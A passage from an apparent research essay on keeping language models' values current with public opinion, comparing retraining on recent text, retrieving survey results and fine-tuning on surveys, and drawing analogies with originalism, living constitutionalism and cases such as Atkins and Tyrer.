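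Nobody can directly observe how much of a change in people's values AI caused, but timing provides some evidence. Most of the recent fall in American acceptance of gay or lesbian relations came between May 2022 and May 2023. ChatGPT was available for only the last six months of that period, so AI is unlikely to have caused much of the fall. That conclusion is less certain for changes in 2026, when about half of American adults use chatbots and 24 per cent use them daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues.

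A developer whose training text ends in December 2021 could update it with writing from the eleven months before ChatGPT's release, which contains very little AI influence. For later text, the developer could look for writers who don't use chatbots. But these people still read what chatbot users write, and they probably differ from chatbot users in age and education, so relying on them could skew the new text more than AI influence would.

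### Whether small influences add up

One reply to these worries is that a small influence is tolerable. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On that basis, someone convinced by a chatbot's good argument holds the new view as genuinely as someone convinced by a book, and a refresh should include that view.

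This reply is weaker if people can't tell good reasons from bad ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

The counterargument is that small influences accumulate over repeated refreshes. Suppose post-training always leaves a model 5 points to one side of the public whose writing it learned from, and over the next year the public moves a tenth of the way towards the model, or 0.5 points. The next refresh trains the model on the shifted public's writing, post-training again leaves it 5 points to the same side, and the public moves another 0.5 points. The total shift in public opinion depends on how much of the accumulated shift fades between refreshes. The table gives this total in points.

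| Yearly refreshes | Nothing fades | Half fades each year | Six-sevenths fades each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The last column uses roughly the rate of fading in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. If that rate applied generally, accumulation would hardly matter. But it comes from single conversations with strangers, and opinions that people form while young, or that their friends come to share, might fade much less.

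If the shift did accumulate, comparing each model with current surveys would not reveal it, because the gap between the model and the public would be 5 points every time. Restarting each refresh from the original pre-2022 model would not stop the shift, because the people whose writing the developer collects would have changed. Comparing each refreshed model with the original would show the total movement since 2022, but not how much of it AI had caused.

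## Supplying current survey results when the model answers

A developer can also leave an old model unchanged and give it recent survey results with each question. This is a form of *retrieval*, which means fetching documents or data when a user asks something and adding them to the model's input. The model never trains on recent text, so writing by chatbots, or by people they have influenced, can't alter what it has learned. People influenced by chatbots do answer polls, but the model receives their answers as a number with a date and a source.

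### From a question to a poll

Suppose that in December 2026 a user asks a model trained on text up to 2021 whether most Americans still support same-sex marriage. The system first has to find survey results on the same question, because closely related questions can give different results. PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) found that 68 per cent of Americans support laws protecting gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people from discrimination, down from 80 per cent in 2022. That 12-point fall is twice the one Gallup found in support for same-sex marriage. The results also have to cover the right population. The same search might return PinkNews' *76% of UK adults support same-sex marriage, poll shows* (2026), which is about the UK rather than the US.

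In Gallup's May 2026 poll, 65 per cent supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage and 32 per cent opposed it. When YouGov (2026) asked in late June whether same-sex marriage should be legal, 54 per cent said yes and 33 per cent said no.

Along with the percentages, the system should fetch each poll's exact wording, answer options, interview dates and the group surveyed (all adults for Gallup, adult citizens for YouGov). Earlier questions in the interview can also affect the results. Gallup lists its results on same-sex marriage separately according to whether it had already asked about gay rights and relations. In 2004, support was 42 per cent in a May poll that had asked such questions first, but 33 per cent in March and 32 per cent in July in polls that had not.

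Next, the system has to weigh the two results. Leaving out people who didn't take a side brings them closer, to 67 per cent at Gallup and 62 per cent at YouGov (54/87). Weighting these by sample size, 1,001 and 1,606, gives

(1,001 × 67 + 1,606 × 62) / 2,607 ≈ 64 per cent

This average looks more precise than it is. Larger samples reduce sampling error but not differences caused by question wording or by how pollsters recruit people. The average also depends on how often each pollster runs the survey. If the system added three more YouGov polls with the same result, the average would fall to about 63 per cent even though nobody had changed their mind. It is safer to average each pollster's results first, give the level as a range, and measure change within a single series.

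The model could then answer that most Americans do, that 62 to 67 per cent of those who take a side are in favour, and that support in Gallup's poll has fallen since 2022. It should give the polls' dates and mention that the two pollsters worded the question differently.

### What five real survey results add

Often no pollster has asked the user's exact question, so the system can fetch only related results. Liu and colleagues, who compared models with three waves of the World Values Survey, also tested whether a few real results help a model estimate answers to other questions. They gave eight models 144 questions from the latest wave. The baseline prompt named no country and contained five example questions with made-up percentages, to be used only as a guide to formatting. A second version told the models to answer as people from a particular country. A third also replaced the made-up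 percentages with that country's real ones. The table gives the average alignment scores.

| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Country named | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Country named, five real results | 0.860 | 0.858 |
| The same, in Chinese or German | 0.877 | 0.890 |

Giving the models five real survey results raised the score well above the baseline for both countries, but about half of the gain for China and all of it for Germany came from naming the country. For Germany, adding the real results to the country's name lowered the score for five of the eight models. With the results added, GPT-5, the best model overall, barely improved for China (0.895 to 0.900) and did worse for Germany (0.913 to 0.898). Asking the questions in German helped more than supplying the German results.

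The choice of examples may explain why the data helped so little. For each country, the model got the same five examples whatever it had to estimate. One of China's was about trust in people one knows personally, which is little help in estimating, for example, views on divorce. The examples also came from the same survey wave as the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether recent data can correct an old model.

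### Learning from surveys instead of looking them up

A developer could instead train a model on survey results, so that it can estimate answers to questions that no pollster has asked. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,362 questions from American surveys, with answers broken down by groups such as Southerners or college graduates. They fine-tuned four models on 3,229 of the questions, all from Pew Research Center, to minimise

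error = sum over options of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the share of the group choosing an option and q is the model's probability for it. As with the news article in the earlier example, putting support for same-sex marriage at 71 per cent when it is 65 adds only about 0.008 to the error, but here the model trains on nothing else.

They tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys. For comparison, they also tested the original models twice, once giving them only the group's name and once adding the group's real answers to the five most similar questions from the training set. The table shows the average distance from the real results, so lower is better.

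| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group named | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Group named, five similar results | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| Fine-tuned on surveys | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

Guessing equal shares for every option would score 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same respondents would score about 0.031. Fine-tuning therefore closed a large part of the gap, while supplying five similar survey results made every model worse. On 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, supplying similar results helped two of the four models slightly, but fine-tuning again did much better.

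This was a hard test for retrieval. The models were base models, which follow instructions poorly, and when given the five results they had to write their estimates in a machine-readable format. Suh and colleagues suspect that the format contributed to the poor scores. The comparison also leaves out the case where retrieval is strongest, when a pollster has asked the user's exact question and the system only needs to report the result.

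The experiment also doesn't show that learning from surveys keeps a model current. The training set covered surveys 61 to 132 in Pew's series, and the test set included survey 26, on firearms, which is older than all of them. Suh and colleagues list changes in opinion over time as an open question. A model fine-tuned on surveys also has a cutoff, the date of the last survey in its training set. A developer could combine the methods by fetching a survey result where one exists and otherwise giving the fine-tuned model's estimate, labelled as an estimate.

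Waiting for newer models to guess better may not work. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, had 47 models answer a survey about work as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. The newest release matched the real sample less well than an earlier one in five of ten product lines, by more than chance would explain, and better in none. They also tested 14 models that give a probability for each answer, and all 14 predicted an individual's answers less accurately than the percentages from other respondents did. The survey covered only 263 people and was about work rather than politics, but the results support fetching real percentages where they exist.

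### When the data contradict the model

Retrieval also works only if the model uses the information it retrieves, and the election study by Parikh and colleagues is some evidence that it may not. Models with web access changed their predictions more often, but the predictions were no more accurate overall. Claude Sonnet with web access changed its figure for Donald Trump almost daily, while GPT-4o gave the same figure throughout.

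The searches may have returned unrepresentative pages, or the models may have found good polls and given them too little weight. The study doesn't separate these explanations. It also asked the models to predict an exit poll, so they had some reason to depart from current polls. In one answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put Kamala Harris at 42 per cent favourable and explained that this assumed she would improve slightly on her current polling. These were 2024 models, and a current model with a database of polls might do much better.

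Models can also disregard numbers in a prompt when told to. When Liu and colleagues changed the percentages in their formatting examples, each model's scores kept almost the same pattern across countries, with correlations of 0.97 or higher. But a change that affected every country equally would not show up in those correlations.

A researcher could measure directly how much a supplied figure counts:

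influence = (answer with figure − answer without) / (figure − answer without)

If a model answers 71 per cent without help and 66 per cent when given a poll that found 65, its answer has moved five points across a six-point gap, so the poll's influence is 5/6, or 0.83. The researcher should repeat the test with false figures, because a model that accepts any number is easy to deceive. However, a model that discounts surprising figures will also discount those that are accurate. For example, training text up to 2021 would give good reason to doubt a poll in which more Americans sympathised with the Palestinians than with the Israelis, but Gallup found this in February 2026.

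### Reporting a view and holding one

The main objection to retrieval is that knowing what the public thinks is different from answering in line with it. Suppose the user next asks whether it is wrong for two women to marry, and the system fetches the same two polls. The model could report them without giving a verdict. It could adopt the majority view, and its verdict would be the same as in 2022. Or it could give each verdict as often as the public does, telling about two in three users that such marriages are fine and the rest that they are wrong. That would earn an excellent alignment score but would be a strange way to advise anyone. The polls can't settle which of these the model should do, because the fact that people hold a view isn't by itself a reason to agree with it.

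Retrieval also doesn't help with requests that don't look like questions about opinion. If two women ask for help planning their wedding, nothing in the request prompts the system to fetch a poll. The model's training determines whether it congratulates them, warns them about disapproving relatives or assumes that one of them is a bridesmaid. Even when the system fetches a poll, the model may combine a new figure with an old explanation. Much of the text written before 2022 describes support for same-sex marriage as rising, so a model could correctly report 65 per cent and then explain why support keeps growing. In the experiments that put a date in the prompt, the date changed the year a model stated but seldom the year its verb tenses implied, which suggests that this risk is real.

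Keeping survey data separate from the model is an advantage. A user can check a fetched figure's source and date, and a developer can remove the figure if it is wrong. Neither is possible for an opinion the model absorbed in training. Gong and colleagues, for example, could not check whether GPT-4o-mini had already learned the results it was estimating, because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. Separation also suits a model meant to serve as a pre-2022 anchor. If AI is changing what people think, such a model can report the new majority view without adopting it, which keeps an older view available for comparison.

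This reply is convincing for questions about public opinion. It doesn't answer the objection for framing and tone, because it amounts to accepting that those will stay outdated. The advantage also disappears if the developer hides the poll data in the model's input, because users then can't check it any more easily than a change made by training.

### Comparison with retraining

Retrieval takes little work to set up, but it adds computation to every question. If the survey results add 1,000 tokens to each prompt and a service receives a million such questions a day, the model reads an extra billion tokens a day. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading one, so 18 days of retrieval would use about as much as one refresh on 6 billion tokens, the size that Öncel and colleagues tested. This comparison leaves out the work of collecting text and repeating post-training,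 which a refresh also requires. Retrieval would use much less computation at a smaller service, and a large one could reduce it by storing answers to common questions.

A system can use a new poll within hours of its publication, while refreshing the model takes much longer to prepare and test. But the retrieved results are only as current as the latest survey. For example, by April, Gallup's latest figure on same-sex marriage is eleven months old. In countries where pollsters rarely ask about moral questions, the latest result may be several years old.

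Retraining on recent text covers more subjects than supplying survey results does. Even SubPOP's 3,362 questions cover only a tiny part of what people ask a chatbot, and few pollsters would ask who should walk a bride down the aisle when she is marrying a woman. Recent writing includes such subjects, although it over-represents people who write a lot.

Retrieval can be manipulated more quickly than a training refresh. A fake poll posted online today could change an answer today, whereas one page in a refresh of several billion tokens would usually have little effect. But the developer can remove a fake poll immediately, while undoing a bad refresh requires returning to an earlier model or training again. Using only approved pollsters would keep out most fakes, but it would give influence to whoever approves them. For example, using only YouGov instead of only Gallup would lower the reported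 support for same-sex marriage by 11 points, though neither figure would be false. Publishing the list of pollsters and showing the question's wording beside each result would make such selection easier to notice.

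## Originalism and living constitutionalism as precedents

Long before language models, courts had to decide how to apply a text that stays the same while people's views change. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, bans "cruel and unusual punishments". A judge ruling on flogging can ask what Americans considered cruel in 1791 or what they consider cruel now. Solum (2019) summarises the dispute: *originalists* hold that the text has a fixed meaning that should bind officials, while *living constitutionalists* hold that constitutional law can and should evolve with circumstances and values.

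*Originalism and the Illusions of Objectivity* (2025) reports that Solum also calls this fixing of meaning "lock-in". Originalists see lock-in as an advantage because it stops judges from changing the constitutional bargain. Weidinger and colleagues used almost the same term, "value lock-in", for a danger of language models.

### The case for a fixed meaning

Modern originalism combines two claims that Solum names in *The Fixation Thesis* (2015). The Fixation Thesis is that the meaning of each constitutional provision became fixed when it was framed and ratified. The Constraint Principle is that this original meaning should constrain what courts and officials do. According to Law & Liberty's *The Challenge of Naming the Modern Originalist Movement*, most originalists seem to accept this definition.

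The first claim is about language. To understand a letter from the thirteenth century, a reader has to know what its words meant then. Solum's examples include the Constitution's promise to protect the states against "domestic violence". In the eighteenth century this phrase meant riots and uprisings, so a reader who took it to mean abuse in the home would misunderstand the clause. A historian could agree with all of this and still deny that judges today should follow the original meaning.

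The best-known argument for originalism comes from a 1988 lecture by Antonin Scalia, then a US Supreme Court justice, published as *Originalism* (Scalia, 1989). Scalia argued that courts can strike down statutes because the Constitution is a law whose meaning lawyers can find out. If it were only an invitation to apply current values, an elected legislature would be better placed to do that. In Scalia's view, elections already keep ordinary law close to current values, and constitutional guarantees exist to keep certain changes in values out of the law, at least until the country has given them the long consideration that an amendment requires.

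Scalia's main practical worry was that judges would mistake their own preferences for society's fundamental values. History at least gives them a standard separate from what they want. He also complained that opponents of originalism could not agree on a replacement, and asked whether judges should get their values from Plato, Locke or "the latest Gallup poll".

He added that a constitution that adapts can take rights away. That year, the Court had upheld the right of a man accused of indecency to face the two girls who had testified against him from behind a screen. Americans may well care more about a child's distress now than they did in 1791. If that change in values altered the meaning of the text, defendants would lose a protection.

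Scalia conceded that originalism has two weaknesses. The historical research is hard, and doing it perfectly for one question about presidential power might take "thirty years and 7,000 pages". Originalism can also lead to results that almost nobody would accept. If a state brought back public lashing, and historians proved that this was not cruel and unusual in 1791, Scalia doubted that any federal judge would uphold the law, and could not imagine doing so himself. He expected most mistakes by originalist judges to read modern values into the past, which would make the theory more moderate in practice. Modern influence similarly reached talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, when its developers used a modern model to judge its answers.

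### The dead hand

The classic objection to a fixed text, which lawyers now call the *dead-hand objection*, is older than the Bill of Rights. In September 1789, Jefferson argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that one generation has no right to bind another, because the earth belongs to the living. Using a French table of deaths, he calculated that half of all people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He thought that leaving people free to repeal old laws would not be enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation stop majorities from getting their way.

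In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written five months later, Madison replied that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each revision would create factions. He argued that people who do not object to an established constitution can be taken to consent to it. He also wrote that improvements made by the dead leave the living with an obligation. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, a video on the exchange, applies this last argument to the Constitution, but Madison was writing about public debts and other commitments that a legislature cannot revoke.

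Strauss (2003) argues in *Common Law, Common Ground, and Jefferson's Principle* that Jefferson's objection is still the central challenge to written constitutions. Few Americans today descend from the people who made the great constitutional decisions, and appeals to a shared national tradition will not persuade people who feel no part of it.

Strauss himself argues that American constitutional law works mostly as common law, a body of rules that judges build up case by case. An extract from Strauss's 1996 article, included in the American Constitution Society's collection *It Is a Constitution We Are Expounding* (2009), gives two reasons to respect old decisions. Rules that many generations have tested deserve the benefit of the doubt, and on some matters, such as the length of a president's term, having an agreed rule matters more than having the best one. Judges may still drop an inherited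 practice if they are quite confident that it is wrong, or if they are less certain but think it terribly wrong. Age alone counts for little, so a recent decision that reaffirms an old one carries more weight than an old one that nobody has reconsidered.

Strauss believes this method restrains judges better than originalism does, because precedents limit them more tightly than disputed history does. But judges must still decide which precedents to follow and when they are confident enough to drop one, and their own preferences can affect those choices.

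Justice William Brennan, Scalia's colleague on the Court, argued more boldly for adaptation. In a speech reprinted by ACS, he said that the ultimate question is what the words mean "in our time", and that claiming to know what the framers would have thought about a modern case is arrogance disguised as humility. But he did not want judges to follow majorities either, because he thought the purpose of the Bill of Rights is to put some values beyond the reach of "temporary political majorities". Scalia, who disagreed with him about nearly everything else in this debate, also would not have let a poll decide a constitutional case.

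### Birching on the Isle of Man

Ten years before Scalia's lecture, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a form of flogging in *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978). In 1972, a juvenile court on the Isle of Man, a British dependency, had sentenced 15-year-old Anthony Tyrer to three strokes of the birch for assault. The judges found by six votes to one that the birching broke the European Convention on Human Rights' ban on "degrading" punishment. They called the Convention "a living instrument" and interpreted it in the light of present-day conditions.

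About 31,000 of the island's roughly 45,000 eligible voters, or 69 per cent, had signed a petition to keep judicial corporal punishment, and the island's parliament had backed it by 31 votes to 1. The European Court of Human Rights gave more weight to penal standards commonly accepted across the member states of the Council of Europe than to the islanders' current views. It also doubted that their support meant they did not find birching degrading, since they might have thought the humiliation was what deterred crime.

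According to the British Institute of Human Rights' *The Living Instrument & Margin of Appreciation Principles*, the "living instrument" principle needs agreement across many countries, so it doesn't mean following the opinion of the people most directly affected. Where European countries disagree, the court leaves national authorities more room to decide. *Between Forbearance and Audacity*, a study of the court, finds that in its early decades it widened the ban on degrading treatment only when the stakes were low and a consensus was emerging.

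### Balkin's combination

The Yale law professor Jack Balkin tried to combine the two approaches in *Living Originalism* (2011). Balkin argues that the original meaning of the Constitution's words binds later generations, but not how the people who adopted them expected to apply them. Some provisions are precise rules that leave nothing to update, such as the requirement that the president be at least 35. Others state general standards or principles, such as the ban on cruel and unusual punishments, and each generation has to work out what they require. In an essay on Strauss's book, Balkin adds democratic politics to the common-law account of how constitutional law changes.

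Scalia had already answered a version of this idea, that "cruel and unusual" had always meant cruel and unusual for the age in question. He said an originalist would have to prove that from the text or from history, and he knew of no historical evidence for it. A judge who assumed it for one clause could assume it for any other. Balkin would reply that a general word is itself evidence that the drafters left the details open, because they knew how to write "thirty-five years" when they wanted to settle something exactly.

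### Counting state laws

American courts have had to measure current values as well as argue about them. Since 1958, the Supreme Court has judged punishments by "evolving standards of decency", a phrase Chief Justice Earl Warren tied to the progress of a maturing society. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Court reconsidered whether states could execute people with intellectual disabilities, which it had allowed in *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989). It called the laws passed by legislatures the clearest and most reliable evidence of contemporary values, and counted those laws again.

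Only two states with the death penalty had exempted this group by the time of *Penry*. The U.S. Supreme Court listed sixteen more that did so between 1990 and 2001. In a six-to-three decision, the majority wrote that the number mattered less than "the consistency of the direction of change". No state had repealed its exemption, the legislatures had voted overwhelmingly for the exemptions, and laws that protect violent criminals are seldom popular. The majority then applied its own judgement, reasoning that the people concerned are less culpable, less likely to be deterred and more likely to confess to crimes they did not commit.

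In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Court used the same method to ban executions for crimes committed before the age of 18, this time by five to four. The totals were the same, but only five states had changed their position since 1989.

| | *Penry*, 1989 | *Atkins*, 2002 | *Roper*, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that had the death penalty but exempted the group | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| States with no death penalty | 14 | 12 | 12 |
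| Both kinds, as a share of all 50 states | 32% | 60% | 60% |
| Exempting states, as a share of states with the death penalty | 6% | 47% | 47% |

Scalia dissented in both cases, citing the last row. He argued that there was no national consensus because fewer than half of the states that executed anyone had exempted these groups. The majority in *Roper* counted states without the death penalty because they reject it for young offenders along with everyone else. Both measures are reasonable. The 60 per cent is the share of all states that forbid the punishment for this group, and the 47 per cent is the share of states with the death penalty that exempt the group. Similarly, Gallup's and YouGov's figures on same-sex marriage differ because of how they count people who do not take a side. Counting states also differs from counting people, since the smallest state counts as much as the largest.

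In his *Atkins* dissent, Scalia also criticized the majority's reliance on the direction of change in state laws. He argued that when nearly every state with the death penalty allows a practice, almost any change has to be towards banning it. He added that the oldest of the new laws was only 14 years old, so nobody could yet know whether legislatures would come to regret them. Gallup's polls on same-sex marriage give some support to this caution, because support was clearly rising as of May 2022 and has since fallen.

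The majority in *Atkins* mentioned opinion polls as further evidence, along with the views of professional bodies, religious groups and other countries. National Review, a conservative magazine, still objects to this. Chief Justice William Rehnquist complained in his dissent that the Court knew too little about the polls' samples, target populations and question wording to rely on them. Anyone who compares a language model with surveys has to answer the same complaint.

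### Counterparts in a language model

A pre-2022 corpus resembles an original meaning because later events cannot change it. But Solum's Fixation Thesis covers only what words meant, whereas a corpus also preserves what its writers believed. On Balkin's account, "cruel" could keep its 1791 meaning while people changed their minds about which punishments are cruel. A model trained only on text from 1791 would learn the word's meaning along with the writers' views on punishment, including that lashing a thief was ordinary justice. A frozen corpus is therefore closest to the version of originalism that Scalia found too harsh to accept.

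A human-only refresh resembles an amendment because it changes the foundation on a known date. But amending the US Constitution usually takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, while a refresh takes one developer's decision. Readers can also see exactly which words an amendment changed, whereas a refresh alters many answers at once, some of them unintentionally, as happened in Öncel and colleagues' updates.

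Retrieval resembles the evolving-standards test because both leave the old text unchanged and consult current evidence when a case comes up. But a court's decision lasts. After *Atkins*, states could not bring back the executions they had banned, so later legislatures could not reverse the trend the Court had counted. Retrieved survey results can move a model's answer in either direction as soon as a new poll comes out. Retrieval also lacks the second half of the test, in which the justices asked whether they had reason to disagree with the legislatures. A poll in a model's input gives the model no reason to agree or disagree with the public.

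### Where the comparison fails

Originalists argue that the Constitution's meaning should bind because elected conventions debated and approved it before it took effect. Nobody ratified a training corpus, which contains whatever a web crawler could reach or a library had scanned. The people who wrote the text were not making rules for anyone, and most did not know that a developer would train a model on it. The Constraint Principle therefore has no obvious basis in the case of a corpus. Strauss's first reason for respecting old decisions doesn't transfer easily either, because a common opinion in a corpus may never have been tested.

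The dead-hand objection is also weaker against recent text. If newcomers replace 2 per cent of adults a year, as in the earlier cohort-replacement example, about 90 per cent of a country's 2021 adults still live there in 2026. Replacing half of them would take about 25 years, and Jefferson thought a law should lapse at that point. The objection is stronger against the older writing in a pre-2022 corpus, and against a developer who plans to keep the same anchor for decades. For now, a model trained on text up to 2021 mostly repeats the past opinions of living people, some of whom have changed their minds.

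A web corpus also contains contradictory views, such as arguments for and against abortion, often from the same week. A court has one agreed wording to interpret, although that wording can be vague. Some scholars think that originalists still have a similar problem, because the founding generation disagreed about what some provisions meant. Fallon (2021), in *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning*, accepts that "two Senators" has always meant two, but argues that for disputed provisions there are only facts about who said and believed what, and no further fact about what the provision meant.

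That objection is serious for a judge who has to find one original meaning. It is less serious for a language model that estimates how often people took each side, since that estimate requires a record of disagreement. But when a user wants a single verdict, the corpus cannot supply a rule for choosing between the views it contains, so the verdict depends on which view was more common, how the user worded the question and what post-training rewarded.

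Finally, the public has no procedure for amending a corpus. Scalia could defend a fixed constitution partly because elections keep the rest of the law up to date, but people who dislike a model's views cannot vote to change them. Jefferson thought the power to repeal laws was a poor substitute for having them expire automatically. Users of a model lack even that power, although they can switch to another model. Written principles, such as Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude, resemble a legal constitution more closely than a corpus does because the company can revise them clause by clause, but it adopts them without a public vote.

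### Whether a model should follow current opinion

The best argument for keeping a model's values current with the public's is that living people have to deal with the results. Someone who asks for help with a condolence letter or a complaint to a neighbour needs to know how readers will take it today. A model that treats a common way of life as strange, or an abandoned one as normal, gives worse help even if it never states an opinion. *ProgressGym* makes this kind of tracking the goal of its PG-Follow task, which scores a system on keeping up with each century's values.

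Scalia's argument about restraint can also support tracking. He wanted a standard that judges do not control. Developers also have preferences, and a published survey restricts them in much the same way as old text does. Neither restricts them completely, since a developer can still choose the pollster or pick a cutoff date at a high or low point in a series.

Updating a model to match "current opinion" requires choosing whose opinion counts. In the case of *Tyrer*, the output of a model that matched opinion on the Isle of Man in 1978 would have endorsed birching, while that of a model that matched penal practice across Europe would not. Democrats and Republicans are similarly divided over same-sex marriage. The model may also have already influenced the opinion it is updated to match.

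Madison's worry about constant revision supports keeping a model's values steady. A model that copied every poll would have turned sharply against immigration in 2024 and back again a year later. A developer could borrow the idea behind the amendment rules, that a change should last before it counts. For example, the developer could move the model away from the 2022 position only when four yearly Gallup polls in a row have each differed from it by at least 5 points in the same direction. In 2026, this rule would have updated the model on gay or lesbian relations, because acceptance has been at least 5 points lower than in 2022 in every poll since 2023. It would not have updated the model on immigration, because opinion reversed, or on birth control, because only the latest poll differs by enough.

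Such a rule delays updates. If opinion drifted steadily by 0.6 points a year, the gap would first exceed 5 points in the ninth yearly poll, but the model would change only after the twelfth, when it was 7.2 points behind. The rule also treats the starting position as correct until the evidence overturns it, and 2022 was a record high for many of Gallup's moral questions. The rule would not protect people from a passing swing in opinion if the model started at the peak of that swing.

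Neither approach determines whether a view is right. The Supreme Court in *Atkins* also asked whether it had reason to disagree with the legislatures. The judges in *Tyrer* appealed to a person's dignity and physical integrity, and said that a degrading punishment is never permissible, however well it deters crime. A developer could likewise give a model some principles that do not change with survey results and would have been as defensible in 2021 as they are in 2026. Examples are reporting evidence honestly, describing each side of a dispute in terms its supporters would accept, and leaving people to make their own decisions about their lives.

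Scalia's objection applies strongly here, because someone has to choose the principles, and people easily mistake their own values for universal ones. General principles are also often too vague to settle specific disputes. Both sides of the abortion debate appeal to human dignity, so instructing a model to respect dignity doesn't determine what it should say about abortion. Strauss's test for dropping a tradition offers some help. It depends on how confident someone is that the practice is wrong and how bad the practice would be if they were right. By that test, a developer could reasonably have a model condemn slavery even in a society where most people supported it, but would have much weaker grounds for having it settle whether gambling is wrong.

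Brennan pointed out that judges cannot refuse to interpret a provision because they find it ambiguous, since the litigants need a decision. A model usually doesn't face this pressure. When a user asks about the morality of abortion, it can set out the arguments, report public opinion and leave the verdict to the user. On contested moral questions, reporting current opinion is better than adopting it. This approach does not work for framing, as in the earlier example of two women planning their wedding, where the users' own account of their lives is a better guide than the opinions of either 2021 or 2026.
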